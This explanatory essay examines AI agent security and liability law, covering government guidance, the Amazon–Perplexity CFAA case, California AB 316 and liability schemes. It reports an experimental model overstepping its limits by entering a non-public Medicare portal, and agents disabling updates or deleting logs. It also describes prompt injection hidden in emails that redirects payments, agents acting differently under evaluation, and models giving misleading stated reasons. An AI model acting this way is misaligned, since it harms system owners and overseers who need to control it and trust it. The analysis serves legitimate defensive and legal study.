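*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most detailed official advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026 with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, work over networks and face many of the same threats. A company should therefore manage AI agents within its existing security programme.

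The guidance covers five kinds of risk:

- **Privilege:** An AI agent has more access than its job needs, like a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings.
- **Design and configuration:** The people who set it up made unsafe choices. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, for example, an attacker can use one that the company has since withdrawn.
- **Behaviour:** The AI agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. If its job is to keep a server running, it might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
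- **Structure:** Errors spread between connected AI agents and tools. One AI agent may invent a fact that the next one treats as true.
- **Accountability:** Nobody can tell which part of a system caused a result, for example when several AI agents handle one payment and each keeps only part of the record.

Older software shares most of these risks, but AI agents can also exploit loopholes in their instructions. The agencies accept that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated and that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. Their claim about IT systems is best read as a view about who should manage the risk and with which tools. That view is convincing because the security team already controls the logins an AI agent needs.

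Their main remedy is least privilege, which means limiting an AI agent to the exact resources, operations and times its task requires and using credentials that expire when the job is done. Each sensitive action needs a fresh check, and the agent must not be able to change its own permissions.

Besides setting a hard cap on orders, the distributor would have to deny the AI agent access to the customer file, since ordering supplies doesn't require 20,000 customers' details. Incident C could not have happened then, whatever the model produced. If some orders ship directly to customers, the distributor could give the agent one address at a time.

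But the agencies go further and advise companies to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers is risky and sensitive, so the distributor ignored that advice when it bought the product.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its rights. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records asked the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

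The compiler used its own permissions to carry out somebody else's request, without checking whether that person was allowed to make it. Nobody had stolen a password, and the compiler worked as its programmers had built it to.

In incident B, the fraudster has no access to the distributor's bank account, but the AI agent does. The fraudster hides a request in an email, and the AI agent uses the distributor's rights to fulfil it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which a company gives a procurement AI agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. Incident B is easier to carry out because the fraudster only has to send an email.

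The usual solution is for the deputy to use the requester's permissions instead of its own. Hardy's compiler could have checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file. An AI agent can't reliably do this, because the model may not correctly identify who made a request. The agencies suggest that AI agents assess how far to trust each source, but a model that a good forgery can fool will sometimes get this wrong.

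Ordinary software around the model can do better. The payment system could accept only suppliers and account numbers that a person has already approved, so the hidden text could not direct money to any other account. The AI agent must also be unable to edit that list, or a fraudster could first ask it to "update our bank details" and then send an invoice. Accountants have long separated editing supplier details from making payments for the same reason. The agencies similarly recommend giving different functions to separate AI agents, so the one that reads email need not be the one that pays.

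This would be less convenient for the distributor, because a person would have to approve each new supplier. But it would have prevented a $400,000 loss without anyone having to solve prompt injection.

### Why the logs can mislead an auditor

After incident B, an auditor of privileged software would rely on the access log, which would show that the purchasing AI agent used a valid credential to make a payment it had permission to make. The entry would look like one for a genuine invoice. In the procurement case, the agencies warn that such logs appear legitimate and delay detection.

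The log shows which account acted but not who caused the action. If a human clerk made the payment, an investigator can ask her why, and she may remember the email. If an AI agent made it, the distributor needs a record of everything the model read before paying, including the hidden text. If the system saved only a summary of the email, that evidence may be gone.

Shared accounts make actions harder to trace. If an AI agent uses an employee's login, its actions are logged under the employee's name, even if the employee had no part in them. The agencies want each AI agent to have its own identity, with keys that it doesn't share. This would separate the agent's actions from the employee's in the log, but anything a thief did with the agent's stolen keys would still be recorded as the agent's.

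An AI agent with broad access might also destroy evidence. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives an AI agent broad permissions so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend that AI agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

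Keeping everything doesn't fully solve the problem either. The agencies note that long chains of reasoning produce very large, repetitive logs, and that tools may act outside the monitored system. For incident B, the auditor would do best to start with the bank's own record, which the AI agent can't alter, and trace the new account number back to the document where it first appeared.

### A permitted purchase can still be a bad one

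The main objection to treating an AI agent as privileged software is that access rights limit the damage it can do but don't show whether a permitted action was sensible. A purchasing agent constantly has to decide whether a purchase is a good idea, while a backup program rarely has to make that kind of decision.

In incident A, a hard cap of $50,000 per order would have stopped the AI agent, but it would not have stopped eight orders of $50,000. The distributor also needs a limit on total spending. If the payment system allowed $100,000 a day and a manager reviewed the orders every morning, unwanted orders could cost at most about $100,000 before the manager had a chance to notice.

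The AI agent could still spend $45,000 on the wrong printer cartridges without exceeding any limit or leaving anything unusual in the log. Tighter limits don't solve this, because an agent that needs approval for every box of cartridges is little more useful than an order form.

The objection is right, but it matters less for large losses than for small ones. Companies put up with some bad purchases from human buyers, and they limit a new buyer's spending because they can't judge the buyer's decisions in advance. A firm limit also helps underwriters, who can price a risk more easily when they know the maximum loss. The limit is much less useful where damage isn't measured in money. An AI agent with permission to publish a blog needs very little access to defame someone, as Scott Shambaugh found.

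### Is it careless to ignore the guidance?

No general rule makes a company liable just because its software is privileged. But a customer suing in negligence over incident C could use the joint guidance to argue that a careful company wouldn't have let a purchasing AI agent read the whole customer file.

The guidance isn't law, and it includes a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. In most American states, breaking a safety statute can by itself establish carelessness, while ignoring voluntary advice is only evidence of it. Still, that evidence could be strong. Since May 2026, a deployer has had trouble arguing that nobody could foresee an attacker misusing a procurement AI agent, because six government agencies had published almost exactly that scenario.

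The distributor might reply that many other companies give their AI agents the same access. Common practice helps a defendant, but it isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have let them avoid. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owner of these two responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

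However, the guidance may be too strict to serve as the legal standard. If using an AI agent for anything sensitive were careless, almost every company whose agent handles payments or customer data would be at fault. A court would more likely consider what each measure would have cost. Removing the customer file would have cost the distributor almost nothing, so the claim over incident C is strong on this point. The customers would still have to overcome the usual limits on claims for purely financial loss.

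In incident B, if the distributor tried to recover its money from the vendor, the vendor could use the guidance to argue that the distributor had ignored official advice about payment rights. The guidance makes little difference to incident A, where the supplier's claim is based on contract.

Some states reward good security directly. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given businesses a defence to tort claims over data breaches if they reasonably follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's. That gives the distributor a reason to manage its AI agent within an established security programme, as the agencies recommend. But the Ohio law concerns unauthorised access, and the AI agent in incident C used valid credentials, so the defence might not apply even if the distributor had followed a framework.

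### Assessing the product instead of licensing the worker

A regulator that treats an AI agent as privileged software would require a security assessment of the product, as the EU will under the Cyber Resilience Act, rather than a professional exam. For a purchasing agent in the Act's default tier, the vendor does this assessment itself, keeps the documents to prove it, and needs no outside approval before selling the product.

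Even an outside assessor would check the AI agent's security, such as safe default settings and protection against intruders, but not whether it chooses good suppliers or understands a lease. Such an assessment could serve the same purpose as the electrical safety certificate on an office machine, but it couldn't replace a broker's licence.

The system owner's permission also matters. OMB makes the head of each federal agency responsible for the security of software that may run on the agency's network. A private company can do the same for its own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved AI agents and having every system block any agent that isn't on it. Unlike a law licence, the owner's permission can be limited to one task, and withdrawing it stops the AI agent at once.

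Treating the agent as privileged software can also work when a deployer replaces the model overnight. The agencies suggest that AI agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code before they use sensitive permissions. A company could then require fresh approval after any change. This is easier when the company runs the model itself than when a vendor runs it and the company sees only the answers.

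The weakness is that the company granting permission also profits from the AI agent. The distributor approved the access that led to incident C, and none of the 20,000 customers had a say.

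## The agent as a remote-access tool

NIST's list of critical software has a category for remote access and configuration management. It covers programs that administer other machines or control them at a distance, such as screen-sharing software and the systems companies use to manage employees' phones. NIST lists these programs because they have extensive access and the machine's user can usually see and control little of what they do.

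A remote-access tool normally has an operator, unlike a backup program, which can run unattended every night, so it is fairly easy to assign blame. If a technician connects to a client's server and deletes the wrong folder, the client blames the technician or his employer, not the company that wrote the screen-sharing program. An AI developer would naturally prefer to be treated like that company, with the user treated like the technician.

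### Commands, location and credentials

| | Technician with a screen-sharing program | OpenClaw on an employee's laptop | The distributor's AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the commands | The technician, click by click | The employee sets a task and the model chooses the steps | The distributor sets a task and the model chooses the steps |
| Where they come from | The technician's computer | The employee's phone and the servers running the model | The distributor's instructions and the servers running the model |
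| Whose credentials | The technician's, or ones the client issued | The employee's | Ones the distributor issued |

An AI agent is much like a remote-access tool in its location and credentials. It often acts on one computer while the model directing it runs on another, and it usually logs in with an account that someone has lent it.

An AI agent is hard to treat as a remote-access tool because its user chooses only a goal and the model selects the clicks. A technician working remotely chooses every click, so every click is his act. The company that runs the model could be called the real remote operator because its servers issue the commands, though nobody there is watching the screen.

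The comparison to a remote-access tool works best when an attacker takes over the agent. The fraudster in incident B uses the AI agent much as a thief uses a stolen remote login.

### OpenClaw on a work laptop

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, is unusually close to a remote-access tool. People install it on their own computers and send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, open files and use a browser while its owner is elsewhere. When Summer Yue's copy started deleting her email, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

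On an employee's laptop, OpenClaw takes commands from outside the company and carries them out with the employee's logins. To a security team, it looks much like the remote-control software that criminals install, so some teams treated it as an unapproved remote administration tool. Because most large companies already keep a list of permitted remote tools and have software that finds the others, these teams could act the same day without deciding what an AI agent is.

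Classifying an agent as a remote-access tool helps with the risk that an outsider takes over a laptop, but it doesn't help much when the model misunderstands the employee. An approved copy of OpenClaw can delete an inbox as quickly as an unapproved one.

Treating an agent as a remote-access tool draws attention to whose permission counts. If an employee lets the software in, that doesn't settle the matter, because the employee may not have the right to grant access to the laptop or the company's systems. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been fighting in court over a similar question.

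### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent that the courts call the Assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can ask it to find and buy something. The law firm Ropes & Gray's case analysis, *Tool or Intruder* (2026), explains how this works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions for the next step. The customer's own browser carries out the step, so Amazon's servers communicate only with the customer's computer.

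Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's AI assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking statute of 1986, a criminal law that also lets some victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what Amazon had authorised. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information this way and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a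 year. Amazon added a claim under a similar California statute.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together, and its users willingly gave it their Facebook logins. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Power Ventures' continued access after Facebook's cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. On that reasoning, a customer's permission doesn't authorise a company to keep using a website after the site's owner has told it to stop.

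Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco accepted this. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It barred Perplexity's AI agents from protected areas of Amazon's store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). Chesney thought it made no difference that customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, because Amazon had not given permission. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

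### The Ninth Circuit's decision

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report on the investment website Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August 2026 the court vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win. Its argument went roughly like this:

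1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The Assistant is a tool and not a person, however advanced it is.
3. To access a computer is to enter the computer system itself.
4. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.
5. So the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The first two steps show only that the Assistant didn't access Amazon in the legal sense, but Amazon was suing Perplexity. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the statutory definition that the court cited, which expressly includes corporations. Only the fourth step clears Perplexity.

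The court used the same step to distinguish its precedent, Power Ventures, in which the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges found a 2022 case about BrandTotal more similar. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, since it clicks and buys, but it doesn't connect Perplexity's servers to Amazon's either.

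The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who used an AI-assisted browser. This is a good reason for caution, but the court's own ruling may expose the same people to liability, because it had just decided that they are the ones accessing Amazon. They are probably authorised because they have accounts, but the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against them.

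The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly, but the court held that it still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The judges also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm. Cooley notes that Amazon had argued, among other things, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

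This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges tried to keep the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether the answer would differ for an AI agent that was more autonomous or contacted a website more directly. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

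On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026), and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, which gave Amazon until 9 December, or later with an extension, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. If Amazon does not do so, the lawsuit continues in the district court without the injunction.

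### Why it mattered which computer contacted Amazon

If Perplexity ran the whole browser on its own servers, as OpenAI did with Operator, the customer's request, the model, its clicks and the order Amazon received would all be the same. But Perplexity's computers would be logging in to Amazon with the customer's account after Amazon had told the company to stay out, which is very close to what Power Ventures did.

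This distinction has some merit. The CFAA is a law against breaking into computers, so it's natural to ask whose computer gained access. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the appeal, thinks the court was right both legally and technically because users operate the tool.

However, Perplexity's servers choose the clicks in both versions. Goldman cites a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that stored its customers' recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. If pressing the button is what counts, the location of the computer shouldn't matter. Goldman also notes that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets and, as he understands the facts, helped them avoid being blocked. He expects courts to look closely at how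 much a provider does for its users. At some point, which nobody has yet defined, the provider will count as the one who acted.

Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to also give developers a strong incentive to run AI agents through users' own browsers and devices. This isn't obviously safer. An AI agent tricked by a hidden instruction could do more damage in a browser on someone's laptop, which may already be logged in to her email and bank, than in a fresh browser on a company's server, which starts with no logins.

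If the distributor runs its purchasing AI agent on its own computers and the agent orders through a supplier's website, the distributor is accessing the website. If the agent's vendor runs it on the vendor's servers, the vendor may be the one accessing the website.

### The Medicare portal

The Ninth Circuit case involved a user who chose to shop at Amazon, whereas in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into an Australian government system that no user had chosen.

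OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had difficulty finding them, it gained access to a non-public part of Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and kept looking there. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, but it did find activity affecting three other Australian public bodies.

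OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and there was no customer's browser between its model and the portal. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, only OpenAI could count as having accessed the system. But the CFAA also requires the access to be intentional. A tool has no intentions, and OpenAI says it never authorised what the model did. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose program had spread across the early internet and crashed computers. He hadn't meant to do damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. OpenAI apparently didn't intend its model to enter the portal. Australian law, which would apply here, has a similar problem, since the main federal offence of accessing restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

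The remote-access comparison fails when there is no operator, and the employee comparison fits better. A clerk who breaks into an archive to find a figure his boss asked for is still doing his job, though very badly, and his employer would probably be liable for it.

OpenAI did answer for it, though in public statements and before parliament. It apologised on 28 September. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon called the breaches accidental and promised immediate notice of any others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear.

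Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would look into whether it could bring criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). A government review later recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Such offences punish a company for lacking reasonable precautions, so prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

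### Incident C without a break-in

The AI agent in incident C had permission to open the customer file. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they open parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as restricted files, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. The customers therefore have little recourse under the CFAA, no matter who was operating the agent. The agent's permission can also prevent an insurance payout, because some policies pay only after unauthorised access.

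The comparison is more useful for deciding whom to ask for an explanation. If the AI agent ran on the vendor's servers and logged in to the distributor's systems from there, the vendor was like an outside support firm with a permanent connection. A customer could reasonably ask both companies why that connection reached the customer file.

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore, suggests that people in Australia affected by this kind of data breach could also consider suing the AI provider for a serious invasion of privacy, and could use court procedures to obtain evidence. But that claim requires the invasion to be intentional or reckless, so an accidental email probably wouldn't qualify unless somebody had ignored clear warnings.

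### Session records and self-identification

Companies that let outside technicians into their systems often record each session, including who connected, from where, for how long and sometimes what was on the screen. For an AI agent, the record should also include the task the user set, everything the model read and each instruction it sent back. For Comet, those records are probably split between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, while Amazon has only a list of page requests that could have come from any shopper.

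The Medicare breach shows that a system owner who has to rely on the operator's records can learn of a breach weeks late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, twelve weeks after the breach.

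The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, since the company was still investigating, but Services Australia would have been in a stronger position with a good record of its own.

An AI agent that identified itself would make such a record much easier to keep. Services Australia could have searched its logs for visits by OpenAI's models and would have known whom to call. A user-agent string is a weak form of identification because any program can send any text. A cryptographic signature on each request is better, since only the holder of the secret key can produce it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way. Neither method helps if the developer doesn't want the website to identify the agent.

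Perplexity had an understandable reason not to identify its AI agent. A website that can recognise an agent can also block it, including for commercial reasons. Amazon earns money from advertisements in its store, and these are unlikely to influence an agent that goes straight to the cheapest charger. Goldman thinks website owners need the power to keep out attackers but will also claim more of that power than they should.

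An AI agent should have to identify itself whenever it logs in, buys something or changes a record, because the website may need to reconstruct what happened. Whether a dominant shop may then turn it away is a separate question, for competition law. But without some protection against blocking, developers will keep hiding their AI agents.

### The system owner's consent

For a remote-access tool, the system owner's permission takes the place of a licence. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighs its customers' consent, because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's systems. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to developers whose own servers access a site.

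When an AI agent runs on the customer's computer, the website has to rely mainly on contract. The court said in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, to show that such terms can be effective. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping public data wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban against hiQ.

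hiQ had broken the agreement itself. Amazon's agreement is with its customers, and suing them for using the wrong browser would be a strange way to run a shop. Closing their accounts is easier, but it punishes the people Amazon most wants to keep. Ropes & Gray mentions other claims that Amazon could try against Perplexity, including unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case its servers.

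Contract is even less help against a company the system's owner has never dealt with. The model that entered the Medicare portal had no account there, and a government agency can't negotiate terms with every company that might be testing a model. Owners of systems like the portal have to refuse access through a technical barrier, backed by criminal law or a regulator.

Goldman also worries that people will break website rules they have never read. The distributor has the same problem, since its AI agent orders from suppliers' websites, some of which may prohibit automated purchasing. With forty suppliers, someone has to read forty sets of terms and reread them whenever they change.

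## Rules written for AI agents

Some lawyers and legislators think AI agents need rules of their own, because every existing category leaves out something important. Few such rules are in force yet. The clearest is a short section of California law known as AB 316.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously, but can still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

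The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument the bill bars, and cited Air Canada's chatbot defence as a failed attempt. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. In September 2025 the Senate amended it to clarify which defences and evidence were still allowed.

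Those remaining defences let defendants recover part of the argument that the ban removes. In incident C, the distributor can't argue that the AI agent acted on its own, but it can make nearly the same argument by saying that no reasonable company would have foreseen a purchasing program emailing out the customer file. The ban still helps the customers, because they can produce evidence of what the distributor knew or should have known, whereas a debate about whether software has a will of its own is of little use to them.

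The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 doesn't determine which of the developer, the deployer and the user is liable, and victims still have to prove carelessness or a defect. In incident B, a vendor sued by the distributor couldn't blame the AI agent, but it could blame the fraudster and the distributor's lax payment controls. AB 316 has little bearing on incident A, where the distributor argues to the supplier that the AI agent had no authority to order.

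A new lawsuit may test the wording of AB 316. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's models, including one in July on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. AB 316 applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", which here is the state, so OpenAI could argue that the ban doesn't apply because the harm fell on other people.

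AB 316 tacitly treats AI as a product or a tool. Its definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, so it includes spam filters as well as AI agents. This breadth is useful because nobody has to argue about whether a program is an agent.

### Bans on AI personhood

Several states have also declared that AI can't be a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law (*Idaho Legislation*) denies personhood to AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Tennessee joined them in April 2026. The word "person" in its code no longer includes AI, an algorithm, a program or any kind of machine, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

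Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI's rights to a hammer's. The bill seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the state has almost no new AI laws and that a sponsor plans to try again.

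Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Banning legal personhood for AI does that, but it leaves open who pays for the harm. Dogs and forklifts, for example, aren't legal persons either, and the law has quite different rules for the harm they cause.

Ohio's H.B. 469 would in effect treat every AI agent as a remote-access tool with an operator. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) explains that it would bar AI from owning property, leading a company or bearing liability, and would hold users liable. That would be hard on someone like Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent for meetings in Davos and woke up to find he had been billed for a sponsorship. H.B. 469 was still in committee in the Ohio House of Representatives in April 2026.

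As a side effect of Tennessee's definition, an AI agent may be unable to break any state law that forbids "a person" to do something, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human or company did it. The Ninth Circuit faced the same problem with the word "whoever" in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

Rost objects that none of these laws expires or provides for scientific review, although researchers disagree about whether AI might one day have experiences. He suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. Liability doesn't depend on whether an AI has experiences, because a victim needs a defendant with enough money to compensate them.

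### Five levels of autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Interface, 2025) borrows from Britain's laws on self-driving cars. When such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat isn't criminally liable for how it drives. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. An insurer compensates the victim quickly, then claims the money from whichever company was responsible.

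Interface, a think tank, would grade AI agents from 1 to 5 by how wide their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside systems they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, an AI agent does narrow jobs under close supervision, and the user keeps most of the liability. At level 5, it decides and acts with little human involvement, and liability moves to the developers, by which Interface means everyone upstream, including the company that trained the model. Interface would often hold developers jointly responsible so that a victim needn't work out which of them caused the harm. It thinks level 5 might justify strict liability.

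Existing categories cover both ends of the scale. A level 1 AI agent is close to a remote-access tool operated by a person, and a level 5 agent is a product whose manufacturer pays for the harm it causes.

Suppose the distributor's AI agent drafts orders and a buyer approves each one, which might be level 3. If the distributor then turns off the approval step to save time, the AI agent moves up to level 4 and some of the liability for incident A moves to the developer, so the distributor owes less after removing the check.

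Interface calls this problem moral hazard and responds that users must still take care in choosing and overseeing an AI agent. That is sensible, but it brings back the ordinary question of whether the distributor was careless, which the levels were supposed to make easier to answer.

The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks. A British regulator has to authorise a self-driving car before anyone can use it, which gives passengers a reason to trust it, but Interface concedes that AI agents have no equivalent approval. The manufacturer also fixes a car's degree of automation, whereas a deployer can change an AI agent's autonomy in the settings. Interface admits that measuring autonomy is an unsolved research problem, and its brief is inconsistent about level 3, the middle of the scale. In one passage responsibility starts to shift away from the user at that level, and in another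 it stays with the user.

### Classifying each step

Yao classifies the specific step that caused the harm, so one incident can involve several types. The scheme has three types, one of which has two subtypes.

| Type of step | Example | Rules that would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person controls each action | Someone runs a search and decides what to do with the results | Product defects and inadequate warnings |
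| Joint planning: the AI agent carries out a person's goal | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for contractors |
| Joint planning: a person carries out the AI's advice | Lawyers file citations that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Drift: the AI pursues a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot steers a vulnerable user towards self-harm | Strict product liability for the developer |

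A court would use the log to classify the harmful step as joint planning or drift. The step is joint planning if a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connects it to an overall goal that a human set, even if nobody authorised the step itself. Otherwise, it is drift. The court would also check whether the AI agent had permission for the step, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without asking, for example by doing something irreversible or binding its user to a contract.

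In incident A, the log might show that stock was low, the supplier offered a bulk discount, and the AI agent decided to order more. Yao would treat this as joint planning and hold liable whichever company left the agent free to make such a large commitment. If the log contains no reason for the order, the step looks like drift, and the developer is strictly liable.

Who pays depends heavily on what the model writes down. A developer would rather be in a joint planning case, where the deployer may share the cost, so it could train its model to state a plausible purpose for every step, whatever the real reason.

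The result is odder in Incident B, where the distributor's claim against the developer would depend on how the fraudster worded the email. If the hidden text asks the AI agent to settle an overdue invoice, the payment fits the distributor's goal of paying suppliers, so the step is joint planning. If the text just tells the AI agent to ignore its instructions and send money, the payment has no connection to that goal, so the step is drift.

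Yao's other proposal, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, is more useful. Despite its name it is a duty on developers, who would have to build four things into an AI agent:

- It describes a high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when it gives advice that someone may rely on.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
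- It keeps tamper-evident logs.

Two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already ask permission before risky technical operations. Yao wants the same pause before legally risky ones, such as signing a contract or publishing factual claims about somebody. This could have stopped incident A (the Davos sponsorship) and incident C (the blog post about Scott Shambaugh). A user who knowingly switches the pauses off would take on more of the fault, but letting an agent send replies automatically wouldn't authorize it to invent accusations against a stranger.

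A judge can also check whether a product has these features without assessing the model's reasoning. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the standard in court, and that people may habitually approve whatever the AI agent asks. But a court can use the standard without the three types. Each feature is a reasonable alternative design, which courts already consider in product liability cases, so its absence could already count as a defect.

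### Leaving it to the judges

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that anyone can design a scheme like this in advance. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that no single person or small group can foresee the complications of such a general technology. He would rather let judges adapt old common-law principles one dispute at a time. Courts have already treated web-scraping and trading bots as their users' tools.

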